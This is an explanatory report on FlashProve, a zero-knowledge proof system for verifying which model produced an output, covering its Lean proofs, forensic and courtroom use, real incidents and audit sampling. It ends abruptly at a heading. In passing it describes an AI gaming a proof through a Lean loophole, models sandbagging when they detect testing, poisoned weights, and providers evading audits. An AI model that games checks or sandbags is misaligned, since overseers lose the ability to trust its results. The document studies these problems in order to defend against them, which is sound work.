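FlashProve checks that the model's arithmetic is right, but a model can calculate correctly and still give a false or dangerous answer. A proof would be equally valid for a cooking time of 7 minutes or 8, whichever the committed model produced, even if that time was wrong. If someone corrupted the weights before the provider published the commitment, for instance by hiding harmful examples in the training data, the proofs would correctly confirm that the corrupted model was running.

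Information from outside the model has the same problem. When an assistant searches the web or queries a database, the results become part of its input. According to Song, FlashProve-Next does not protect the truth of these results. FlashProve doesn't either, because the statement it proves takes the input as given.

A proof also doesn't show what anyone intended. If a chatbot recommends an unsuitable investment, a proof might show which weights produced the first word of the advice, but not whether the company meant to mislead the customer, overlooked a fault or had never tested the chatbot on financial questions.

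### What the Lean proofs cover

All of this assumes that FlashProve works as its designers intended. A cheat who finds a mistake in a proof system may be able to "prove" anything. Anthropic's team therefore used Lean to prove three properties of the protocol, each of which matters to different people.

Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement can always convince the verifier. This protects honest providers from false accusations, but only for statements about the integer model.

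Soundness means that a dishonest prover has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. Customers, auditors and courts rely on this property. It depends on the hash function behaving as it should, which nobody has proved for any hash function in practical use.

Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, which protects the provider's weights. 孙 reports that the Lean proof of this property covers requests the prover handles one at a time, but not yet batches, which make proving about six times faster per token. A provider would thus have to choose between the complete formal guarantee and the speed Anthropic advertises.

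The three properties depend on different parts of the software. Soundness depends on the verifier, which has to reject proofs of false claims whether they come from a bug in the prover or a dishonest provider. A bug in the prover could also make honest proofs fail, or it could leak the weights, perhaps by reusing random numbers, while the customer's verifier still accepted the proofs. Pogorelec notes that people have to review the prover by traditional means. The provider bears most of the risk of a missed bug.

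Lean appealed to the team partly because Claude, by 杨's account, did most of the work, including much of the writing, programming, testing and reviewing. 杨 also reports that Lean files make up 95.2% of the repository, or almost 400 megabytes, which would fill well over 100,000 printed pages. A reviewer would have to follow each of Claude's choices in ordinary code or an ordinary mathematical argument. But a computer checks every step of a Lean proof, so it doesn't matter how strange the proof is or who found it. People only need to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses.

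That reading is essential because Lean cannot check whether a theorem states what it was meant to state. Suppose the soundness theorem stated only that *some* weights would produce the output, without requiring them to be the committed weights. Such weights exist for almost any output, so the theorem would be true, fairly easy to prove and useless to a customer. Pogorelec reports that people have to check FlashProve's Lean statements by hand, and that the repository includes an interactive visualiser to help them. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal, also a co-author of FlashProve, describes using Claude to formalise the main theorems of VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to other proof systems and relies on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments. Dalal found strong evidence that the theorems followed from their assumptions, but did not consider this a substitute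 for thorough peer review.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) takes a similar view of Lean code in general. The post, from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, argues that such code provides an important signal, but that readers need to run some tests first if an AI wrote it. Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, and an AI under pressure to finish a proof may find a loophole instead. One loophole is Lean's placeholder "sorry", which lets an author skip a proof and fill it in later, but a simple search will find any that remain. Song reports that FlashProve-Next's Lean files contain none and use only standard axioms. A misleading definition is harder to find because it can look normal.

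### From the Lean protocol to the running code

The theorems apply to the protocol as the team wrote it in Lean, which may differ in places from the paper and from the programs people run. 孙 reports that an AI wrote the C++ and GPU programs from the Lean version, and that nobody has proved them equivalent to it.

Having two verifiers reduces this gap. The soundness theorem covers the slow Lean verifier, and the reason to trust the fast C++ one is that it agrees with the Lean verifier on the test proofs. This agreement is good evidence that the C++ program handles ordinary proofs correctly, but weaker evidence about malicious ones, because a cheater would look for a rare input on which the two programs differ, and the tests can easily miss it.

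A customer who checks hundreds of replies a day could use the fast verifier, while a court's expert with one disputed reply could wait for the slow Lean verifier. If the two disagreed, the expert would have good reason to trust the Lean result. The disagreement would also be serious because the fast verifier might already have accepted other false proofs.

Narrowing the gap further may soon be practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Compiled code is what a processor runs, so these proofs leave no gap between a design and its program. FlashProve's C++ verifier would be a sensible next target because it is much simpler than the prover and needs no GPU. A proof that it accepts exactly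 what the Lean verifier accepts would extend the soundness guarantee to the program that most people would use.

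## Can it tie a harmful output to a specific model?

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether the shop's descaler is safe to use with bleach, and the reply begins "Yes". Many descalers are acids, which release chlorine gas when they mix with bleach, and the customer ends up in hospital. The customer shows an investigator a screenshot of the reply. The shop buys its chatbot's replies from a provider through a routing service, and the provider has published a FlashProve commitment. The provider says that its model does not give such advice, and that either the customer edited the screenshot or the routing service used somebody else's model.

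This invented incident suits FlashProve unusually well because the dangerous word is the first token of the reply, which is the token a proof covers by default, and the whole exchange fits into 1,024 tokens.

### What the investigator has to collect

| Evidence | Who holds it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The full input, as tokens | The provider; the shop knows its own system prompt, and the customer knows only the question | The provider added hidden instructions, or kept no copy |
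| The output | The customer, the shop and the provider | A screenshot is easy to edit |
| The commitment | Anyone, once the provider has published it | The provider publishes it only after the dispute begins |
| The proof | The provider, which alone can make one for private weights | The provider never made it, or won't hand it over |
| A record of the time | The provider, the routing service and the shop, in their server logs | Each company can edit its own log |

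The input is usually the hardest item to get. It has to be exact, down to how the text divides into tokens, because the same text can often be divided in several ways and the model's scores depend on which one the provider used. Solberg therefore has Sable's verifier tokenize the text itself and reject any proof whose input begins with instructions the verifier has not seen.

The commitment must also be older than the dispute. Otherwise, a provider could retrain the model to answer "No", commit to the new weights and correctly prove that the retrained model gives safe advice. For the same reason, Solberg wants verifiers to get commitments from a public registry and never from the server under suspicion.

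The investigator may also need to know whether the company that ran the model had permission to use the model's name. According to *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, an internet standards proposal that a later draft has replaced, a recipient can't tell whether the developer authorised the service that replied, and attribution currently depends on that service's own claim.

### If the provider made a proof at the time

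The investigator obtains the file, checks it in about 17 seconds and reads the input. If the input contains the customer's question, the shop's system prompt and nothing else of note, the provider's defence fails, because its model does give this advice.

The rest of the reply still matters. "Yes, but rinse the surface thoroughly in between" is much safer advice than "Yes" alone, but the default proof is the same for both. The optional check of every token would cover the rest, but a reply that someone has cut short still passes it, so a customer could crop the warning out of the screenshot undetected. The investigator therefore also needs the provider's or the shop's copy of the full reply.

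### If the provider makes the proof later, from its logs

A provider could log every request and make a proof only when somebody complains. The tokens of a full-length request take up about 4 kilobytes, so logging a million requests would take about 4 gigabytes of storage. A million proofs would take up almost 19 terabytes and require a great deal of computing to make.

To do that, the provider has to keep the conversation, the exact weights of the model version it was using (about 232 gigabytes for Llama 4 Maverick), and the secret random numbers behind the old commitment. Each commitment supports a limited number of proofs, so the provider should also reserve a few of them for disputes.

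A later proof can help an honest provider. Suppose the provider serves the integer model with greedy decoding, so every input has exactly one correct next token. If the provider proves that the customer's input leads to "No", the committed model cannot have produced "Yes" for that input. This doesn't clear the provider, which may have been running a different model that day. With random sampling, the proof wouldn't rule out the committed model either, because "Yes" might still come up three times in ten even if "No" is the most likely answer.

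All of this depends on the log containing the real input, and a dishonest provider can change the log. The provider could write an entry in which the customer asks for "the most dangerous answer a shop assistant could give". If the model begins its reply with "Yes", the provider can make a valid proof and blame the customer. Such an input is easy to find, since language models will usually repeat a sentence when told to.

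### If there is no proof

A valid proof is evidence that a specific model produced the output, but a missing proof doesn't establish whether the provider is responsible. A provider that refuses to make one or has deleted its logs looks suspicious, though an honest provider may also be unable to make one, for instance because the conversation was too long.

When a model's weights are private, only the provider can make the proof. A provider that might lose a lawsuit because of a proof can withhold it and hand over only the proofs that help its case. This is less of a problem when the weights are openly published, because investigators can run the model without the provider's help, but they would still lack the provider's hidden instructions.

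There are also good reasons to delete logs. A provider that keeps every prompt for years in case of a dispute also stores any secrets its customers put in them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Someone did try, and OpenRouter, a large routing service, disconnected three providers.

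A missing proof would matter more if the provider had promised one for every reply and served a model that always made one possible. The provider would then have broken its promise, whatever the reason. A contract or an incident-reporting law could require such proofs.

### If only the text survives

If the customer deletes the conversation and a friend posts the reply online without the question, FlashProve can't be used, because it proves that a model produced an output for a particular input. The investigator could ask the provider to search for inputs that produce the text, but finding one wouldn't identify the model, because almost every model will produce the text for some input, such as an instruction to copy it.

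A watermark might show which company's models wrote a longer passage. Statistical tests of writing style are riskier. *AgentProv* (2026), which proposes a way to audit models that use tools, warns that a provider's hidden system prompt can change the text enough to make an honest provider look as if it had swapped models. It also notes that many services discard the text when a model calls a tool and pass on only the action. If an AI agent orders the wrong chemical or deletes a database, there may be no text to examine.

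### What ties a proof to a real conversation

The forged log entry works because a FlashProve proof contains no date and no evidence that anyone sent the input. The proof also doesn't identify the company that made it. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes an earlier pledge by Anthropic to develop a way of "signing" outputs so that they can be attributed to specific weights. An ordinary digital signature identifies the signer, but anyone with the weights and the secrets behind the commitment could make a FlashProve proof.

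The missing date weakens one of Anthropic's own suggestions. 孙 reports that a company could prove, before it releases a software patch, that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens looking for security holes and found none. If attackers later broke in through the patch, the proof would be useful evidence that the company had taken care. But at the speed Anthropic measured for checking whole replies, one H100 could prove a million reply tokens in about seven hours, so a company that had skipped the search could produce the same evidence after the break-in.

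Fairly ordinary tools can supply what is missing, and the most useful is probably a signed receipt that the provider sends with the reply. In a blog post on verifiable inference, vrypan (2026) lists what such a receipt might contain, including the model and its version, hashes of the input and output, the time, and a signature. The receipt shows that the signer vouches for the result, but not that the model ran correctly. vrypan considers this enough for many purposes and compares it to trusting a software publisher's signature on a program.

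Song objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion. A receipt alone is therefore a poor way to catch a provider that swaps models, because the provider can sign a lie. In an incident, however, the receipt holds the provider to an account it gave before it knew there would be a dispute. The provider can no longer deny sending the reply, and it can't replace the customer's question with a more incriminating one, because the hash would not match. The investigator can then demand a proof for exactly that input, output and commitment. The provider can also keep its system prompt confidential unless a court orders it to reveal the text. It should add a random number before hashing, or somebody could work out a short prompt by testing guesses against the hash.

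To date its receipts, a provider could put each day's receipts into a Merkle tree and publish the root that evening. If the tree holds about a million receipts, 20 hashes are enough to show later that one of them belongs to it. This proves that the receipt existed by that evening, so nobody can have invented it after the accident.

A random number chosen by the customer can show that a receipt is newer than the request. The customer's software sends a fresh number with each question, and the provider has to include it in the receipt. This works because nobody could have known the number beforehand. Song's design requires at least 128 random bits per request, because otherwise a provider could reuse an old reply together with its proof. In Sable, the number also determines the random choice of tokens. Solberg points out that a provider could still refuse requests until a number produces a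 reply it likes, and suggests that customers count refusals. With greedy decoding there is no random choice to influence, so a Sable provider can reuse an old proof when somebody repeats a question. Solberg calls this harmless, which is true for a customer who wants the right answer, but an investigator can't use such a proof to establish when a conversation took place.

A long conversation needs another safeguard because a provider might omit an earlier message, such as the customer's mention of a child in the house. Song links each turn's record to the previous one, so removing a message breaks the chain. The customer has to keep the latest link to detect whether the provider has gone back and started a different branch.

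Even with all this, evidence of what was running on the server would have to come from the hardware. Miller describes services whose chips sign certificates of the code they run, with copies in public logs so auditors can later check what ran on a given day.

### Proofs arrive after the harm

A single proof takes more than a minute to make and check, and a batch takes longer. The customer with the descaler reads "Yes" within a second or two, and may have poured in the bleach before the check is finished. 孙 notes that if an intruder used the replies to leak information, nobody can take that information back.

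Waiting for a proof is practical when the action is rare and serious. A company could hold a large payment or a change to its live software for the roughly 75 seconds a single proof takes, especially if the model's decision is a single token such as "approve". Few people would wait that long for every chat message.

Late proofs can still stop a problem from continuing. Suppose a service sends a million replies a day and the provider proves one in a thousand, chosen at random after the replies have gone out. If an intruder alters 1% of the replies, each day's sample will contain about ten altered ones, so the provider should notice on the first day. An intruder who alters a hundred a day will probably last a week or more, and one who alters a single reply to one victim has a 99.9% chance of escaping detection. These figures assume that every altered reply fails its check and every unaltered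 one passes, which requires the provider to serve the integer model with greedy decoding and the check to cover the altered token.

### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May. It said the change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on changes to them and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

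A FlashProve proof for one of these replies would have been valid, because a proof takes the input as given and, by xAI's account, somebody had changed the input rather than the model. Users would have needed the system prompt to check the proof, and once they had it, they could have read the added instruction without any cryptography.

Proofs could have tested xAI's explanation, though. The company could have proved that its model gave the strange reply with the altered prompt, then proved the model's reply to the same question with the old prompt. If the replies differed but the weights were the same, outsiders would have had good evidence that the instruction caused the strange reply. The proofs would have needed to cover more than one token, because both replies might begin with the same word. Identifying the person responsible would require access logs.

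Two months later, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, xAI blamed a code update "upstream" of the bot and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Outsiders had no way to check this. A proof that the same weights produced the posts from the logged inputs would have supported xAI's claim, provided xAI had committed to those weights before the update.

Song's FlashProve-Next would reveal more, because its published identifier covers the hidden prompts as well as the weights. After an unauthorised prompt change, the provider could no longer prove its replies under the old identifier. It could publish a new one, but people could notice that. Neither the failed proofs nor the new identifier would reveal what the new prompt contained.

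### Anthropic's three faults, August and September 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's replies had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of quietly using a weaker model at busy times. According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the company found the causes on 12 September, more than five weeks after the earliest fault began. Anthropic then published a postmortem attributing the problems to three separate faults. It explained that each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports hard to interpret (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

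| Fault | What went wrong | What a FlashProve check might have found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, up to 16% of them in the worst hour | Mismatches, if those servers used different weights or settings |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave high scores to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English reply | Obvious mismatches, even under a loose rule |
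| Compiler fault | Servers sometimes dropped the highest-scoring token before choosing | Mismatches under greedy decoding, but few under a loose rule, because the next-best token is usually plausible |

In the last two faults, the weights were right but the servers handled them wrongly. FlashProve would repeat the calculation on separate hardware, where the fault would probably be absent, so the results would differ. But Anthropic had the weights, so it could have repeated the calculation itself and compared the results without making a proof. That would have found the corrupted output just as well, with far less computation. The cryptography is necessary only when somebody outside the company wants to check.

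Willison's blog post about the faults, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders could have checked this by requesting proofs for a random sample of replies from busy periods, and valid proofs would have been good evidence for it. However, the faults would have made some of the proofs fail, and a user could easily have taken those failures as a sign that Anthropic was cheating.

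A dispute in 2026 concerned a deliberate change to a model's behaviour. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable, which describes the model and its safety tests, on 9 June. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that, according to the card, Fable's behaviour would silently get worse when a classifier detected people using it to develop frontier language models. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that companies should take guarantees about what happens during inference as seriously as the documents that set out how their models should behave.

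Whether a proof would expose a measure like this depends on how the measure works. If the provider switched to weaker weights, it could not prove the replies under Fable's commitment unless the weaker model chose the same tokens. If the provider adjusted values inside the model while it ran, the calculation would no longer match that of the committed model. But if the provider added a hidden instruction to answer badly, the proof would be valid, and only someone who saw the full input would notice.

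### Machine records in court

The customer with the descaler may not need to identify the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its website chatbot's wrong advice about refunds, even though Air Canada gave no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. The model's identity is more likely to matter afterwards, when the shop, the routing service and the provider argue about which of them should pay.

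In a US federal court, the customer first has to authenticate the screenshot. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it claims. The customer's own testimony is often enough, and a cryptographic proof is not required. The other side can still argue that the screenshot is fake, and the jury decides how much to believe.

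Two rules in force since December 2017 let a party authenticate electronic records without calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces an accurate result. The provider's engineer could certify its server log under this rule. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification authenticates the copy. That process is usually a comparison of hashes, and a forensic expert could use it to certify a copy of the conversation on the customer's phone. The party must notify the other side, which may challenge the certificate.

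Both rules deal only with authenticity. A certificate under Rule 902(13) might establish that a log came from the provider's logging system, but the log could still contain the wrong model name if the server that wrote it had the wrong name in its settings. A FlashProve proof would be a useful addition because it links the output to the model's weights, and the opposing expert could check it without trusting the engineer. The log would still be used to show the date and the customer.

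Courts may soon examine the reliability of such evidence more closely. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. Those standards include sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not in force. A proposal also needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and review by Congress, so on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

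The rule would not affect the chatbot's "Yes", because the customer offers it as the cause of an injury, not as accurate advice. It could affect the verifier's result, which a party would offer as accurate. That party would probably call a cryptographer, and Rule 702 would then apply directly. The cryptographer could cite machine-checked proofs and a negligible chance of error. The other side could object that FlashProve is an unmaintained research prototype, that nobody has proved its fast verifier correct, and that the integer model is not the one the customer used.

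Courts also have some power over providers' logs. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case brought by news publishers. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. It can do this only if that party had a duty to preserve the records and the court finds that it intended to deprive the other side of them. A provider that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone complains, would normally avoid this presumption.

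The context of a reply can be harder to agree on than which model produced it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Linked and signed records of the whole conversation could show whether either side had left anything out, but a proof that GPT-4o's weights produced a particular sentence would not settle that dispute.

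## Can it show that the deployed model is the one that was tested?

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, the model on which Anthropic later tested FlashProve. Willison's *Llama 4* quotes Meta's announcement, which credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better reply. The score put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the version that earned it was not the one available to the public.

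In response to complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The model's replies were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also changed its rules and ranked the released version, which came 32nd, as Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that tuning a version to reach the top had been "relatively easy" (quoted in another post by Willison, 2025).

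Proofs of inference would have exposed the difference between the tuned and released models. Their weights differed, so Meta could not have proved most of the tuned model's replies under a commitment to the released weights. LMArena didn't need cryptography because Meta had published the released model's weights, so anyone could run that model and compare. If those weights had been private, LMArena would have had to trust Meta's claim that the ranked model was the one customers got.

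### An audit in four steps

Suppose a hospital group wants a model that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and hires an auditor to test one with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. With FlashProve, the audit could go like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment before it sees any of the questions.
2. The auditor sends the questions. The provider answers them and makes a proof for each answer.
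3. The auditor checks the proofs, works out the score and prints the commitment in the report, along with the system prompt and the decoding settings.
4. Once the hospitals are using the model, the auditor regularly picks real requests at random and asks the provider to prove the replies under the same commitment.

So far this procedure is only a proposal.

The provider publishes the commitment before it sees the questions, so it can't train a special model for them. The proofs stop it from answering with a stronger model than the one it plans to sell. Each answer is a single token, so at the speed Anthropic measured, one H100 would need about 2.6 hours to prove all 1,000 answers, and the auditor would download about 19 gigabytes.

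The score applies to the integer model, because the proofs confirm that model's answers. If the provider serves a floating-point version to the hospitals, the auditor has tested a model that is similar but not identical to the deployed one.

Proofs also make it harder to keep the auditor's questions secret. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on these questions without consent, because a test no longer measures a model fairly once the model has trained on it. But making a proof requires the exact input, so the provider has to keep every question at least until it has made the proof. The auditor could require the provider to make the proofs immediately and then delete the questions. It could also include distinctive made-up items among the questions, which Brundage and colleagues call canary data, and later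 check whether a new model has memorised these items.

### Provable test scores before FlashProve

South, Camuto and colleagues proposed most of this procedure in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). Developers would publish test scores with proofs that weights with a particular hash had produced the answers. A user who later doubted a reply could challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with the same hash. The developer could send replies immediately and make the proofs afterwards, which they call "predict, then prove".

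The team demonstrated the idea with ezkl, a toolkit that converts many kinds of model into a form a zkSNARK can handle. One small network read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, and the proofs for the whole test set took up less than 100 megabytes. The largest models they used were small language models such as nanoGPT, a replica of GPT-2, which completed a sample of programming exercises. Each token needed its own proof, though the developer could make them in parallel.

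South and colleagues also considered how much of the test to publish. If the developer releases every answer with its proof, outsiders can look for faults that the test was not designed to find. They might discover that a face-recognition system with a good overall score does much better on white and male faces. But a competitor could use the same answers to train a copy of the model. The developer could instead publish only the number of correct answers, with an additional proof that the count is right. FlashProve's proofs cover individual requests, so readers of the hospital audit would have to trust the auditor's count or see the questions and answers themselves.

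A proven score can still be misleading. The developer may have trained the model on public test questions, or tried many models and committed to the one that scored highest. If fifty models would each average 80% on such questions, the best of them will score about 83% on a set of 1,000 by chance. An auditor can avoid both problems by choosing new questions after the provider has published its commitment.

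### How many live replies to check

Proving every reply would be very expensive, so the fourth step relies on random samples. Suppose the provider secretly sends a fraction *f* of requests to another model. One random check misses these requests with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of picking at least one is therefore

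> 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the provider substitutes 1% of requests, 299 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. The table gives the number of checks needed for other shares and their costs, based on the figures Pogorelec and Razzaq report for FlashProve in batches of 24.

| Share substituted | Checks needed | Size of proofs | Proving on one H100 | Checking on one thread |
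|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.5 GB | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 1.1 GB | 11 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 5.6 GB | 48 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 56 GB | 7.7 hours | 17.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 563 GB | 3.2 days | 7.3 days |

The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the service, so 299 are enough for a service handling either 100,000 or 100 million requests a day. Such an audit has only recently become practical. Constantin reports that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At that speed, 299 full-length proofs would take about six months.

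An auditor may pick a substituted request and still not catch it, because FlashProve's default proof covers only one token and a cheaper model will often choose the same first token as the committed one. If it does so 80% of the time, only one substituted request in five fails its check, and the auditor needs about 1,500 checks instead of 299. The optional check of every token largely solves this, though a rounded copy of the committed model might still pass often.

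The calculation also assumes that the provider serves the integer model. With a floating-point version and Solberg's lower disagreement rate of 6.8%, checking one token in each of 299 honest replies would produce about 20 failures, so the auditor would have to look for a slight increase above that number. If the substitute model's first tokens failed the check 30% of the time, detecting substitution in 1% of replies with similar confidence would take roughly 130,000 checks, or two weeks of proving on one H100.

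A sample of the whole service may also provide little evidence about a particular customer's requests. If the hospitals send one in a thousand of the provider's requests, a sample of 299 has only a 26% chance of including any of theirs. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from the hospitals' requests.

### Why the provider must fix its log first

The provider can cheat easily if it can still change its log after learning which requests the auditor has picked. It runs the committed model on those 299 requests, writes the new replies into its log and proves them. Every proof will be valid, even if all the customers received replies from a cheaper model.

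To prevent this, the provider could publish a daily Merkle root for its whole log, as it might for signed receipts, along with the total number of entries. The auditor would draw the sample only afterwards. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for monitoring data centres, likewise draws random samples from "pre-committed records". CommitLLM, which the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems developed with the company LambdaClass, also has the provider commit first and undergo an audit later. It is meant for models with public weights and avoids the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require.

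The provider must not influence which requests are checked, even indirectly, so the auditor should supply a new random number for choosing the sample after the provider has published the root. Calculating the sample from the root alone, as the Fiat–Shamir transform would, avoids waiting for the auditor, but it lets the provider privately try different versions of the log until one gives a sample with no substituted requests. If the provider substitutes 1% of requests, it has a 5% chance of escaping 299 checks, so it would need to try only about 20 slightly different versions.

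A fixed log can still be incomplete. The provider could leave out the requests it sent to the cheaper model, and the auditor would never pick them. Customers can help detect this by checking that their own requests are in the tree. If the provider omits 10,000 requests and customers check one request in a thousand at random, the chance that nobody notices is about 1 in 22,000. The data-centre design records traffic with network taps, so the evidence does not depend on a log that the provider wrote.

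The provider could also log a different reply from the one it sent the customer. To make such an entry pass, it would normally have to run the committed model as well as the substitute, which would cost more than running the committed model alone. This would not save money, but a provider might do it to influence what customers read. The signed receipts described earlier would expose the change, because the customer's receipt would not match the log.

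The auditor also has to decide what to do when the provider cannot produce a proof. If the auditor accepts excuses for 2% of the sample, a provider can use a different model for 1% of requests and excuse the missing proofs. The limit of 1,024 tokens is a bigger loophole, because long requests cost the most to serve and a dishonest provider would save the most by substituting another model on those.

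### When the provider recognises the auditor

Real requests to a hospital's model contain private medical information, so the auditor may prefer to send its own questions. The provider might recognise these by the account name, the network address or the wording of a well-known test, and use the committed model only for them. The 95% figure would then apply only to the auditor's questions.

Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the difficulty of protecting safety tests from deception the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. FlashProve offers some protection against this kind of cheating because the proof comes after the reply. As long as the sample of replies to be checked comes from all the traffic, the provider does not know when it answers a request whether anyone will ask for a proof.

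The hospitals could also check the proofs for their own requests and tell the auditor only how many passed. The hospital group would then not need to share any patient data beyond what it already sends to the provider.

No sampling method can deal with a model that can itself tell when it is being tested. Such a model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities (called sandbagging) and then perform at its full ability for customers. The weights are the same in both cases, so every proof is valid. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to look for sandbagging partly by examining the model's internal calculations, which FlashProve is designed to hide.

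### New versions and changes outside the weights

Providers update their models often, and any change to the weights requires a new commitment. Such changes include fine-tuning (further training), rounding the weights to a different number format, and adding adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for one customer or task. Each setup takes about 39 minutes, so a provider with 500 customer adapters would need almost two weeks on one machine to commit to all the resulting models, and the auditor would need much longer to test them.

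The commitment does not show how much the model has changed. Rounding the weights slightly and replacing the model entirely both produce a new value that looks unrelated to the old one. An auditor might want to run a short test after a minor update and a full audit after a major one, but would have to rely on the provider to say which kind it was.

The limit on how many times a provider can use a commitment hardly matters for this kind of audit. A daily sample of 299 requests fits into 13 batches, and at that rate one commitment would last about 145 years.

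Many important changes do not affect the weights. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the system around a model that make audit results out of date. The table shows how some common changes would appear to an auditor who kept checking samples.

| Change after the test | What the auditor would see |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or an adapter | Failed checks, wherever the change affects the reply |
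| A new system prompt | Valid proofs, with a different prompt in the input |
| A new search tool | Valid proofs, with the tool's results in the input |
| A looser safety classifier | Valid proofs and no other sign |
| A rule that sends some customers to another model | Failed checks, if the sample includes those customers |

A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests or replies and blocks dangerous ones. Suppose an auditor asks a service for help making nerve gas, and the classifier blocks every attempt. The auditor reports that the service is safe in this respect. A month later the provider loosens the classifier because it keeps blocking legitimate chemists. The language model has not changed, so all the proofs are still valid, but the service is more dangerous than the one the auditor tested.

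In principle, the provider could commit to the classifier too. The auditor could then ask for two proofs for each sampled request and check the log to see whether the provider followed the classifier's output. This would work only if the prover supported the classifier's architecture and the auditor knew that the classifier existed.

### What auditing standards ask for

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives the most detailed account so far of how an auditor should check what a company has deployed. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes independent audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust.

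| Level | Duration | Evidence about what the company runs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's own statements | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Statistical signatures that link tested and deployed models | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Continuous monitoring and cryptographic records | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year |

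The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-2, auditors have to verify that the systems they examine are the ones the company deploys. A FlashProve audit could do this more reliably than statistical signatures, which the provider might imitate. The cost of 299 proofs would be trivial in a million-dollar audit.

Brundage and colleagues had already suggested combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to detect changes in a deployed system. Ten months before Anthropic released FlashProve, they said the computation was still too inefficient for practical use at scale. FlashProve partly removes that obstacle for audits based on samples, at least for short requests.

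It would not be enough for the two highest levels, which require evidence about what the company has not disclosed. A developer may have research models that only its staff use, previews for business partners and special versions with weaker safeguards. The paper warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that the main product is safe but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Proofs for the main product's replies would not reveal that system.

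The paper also proposes that certificates lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds. A change in the commitment would make a good trigger, because a computer can compare two values without judgement. But even a tiny change to the weights would then make the certificate lapse, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not agreed on which changes should require a new assessment.

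### What outside evaluators can see in 2026

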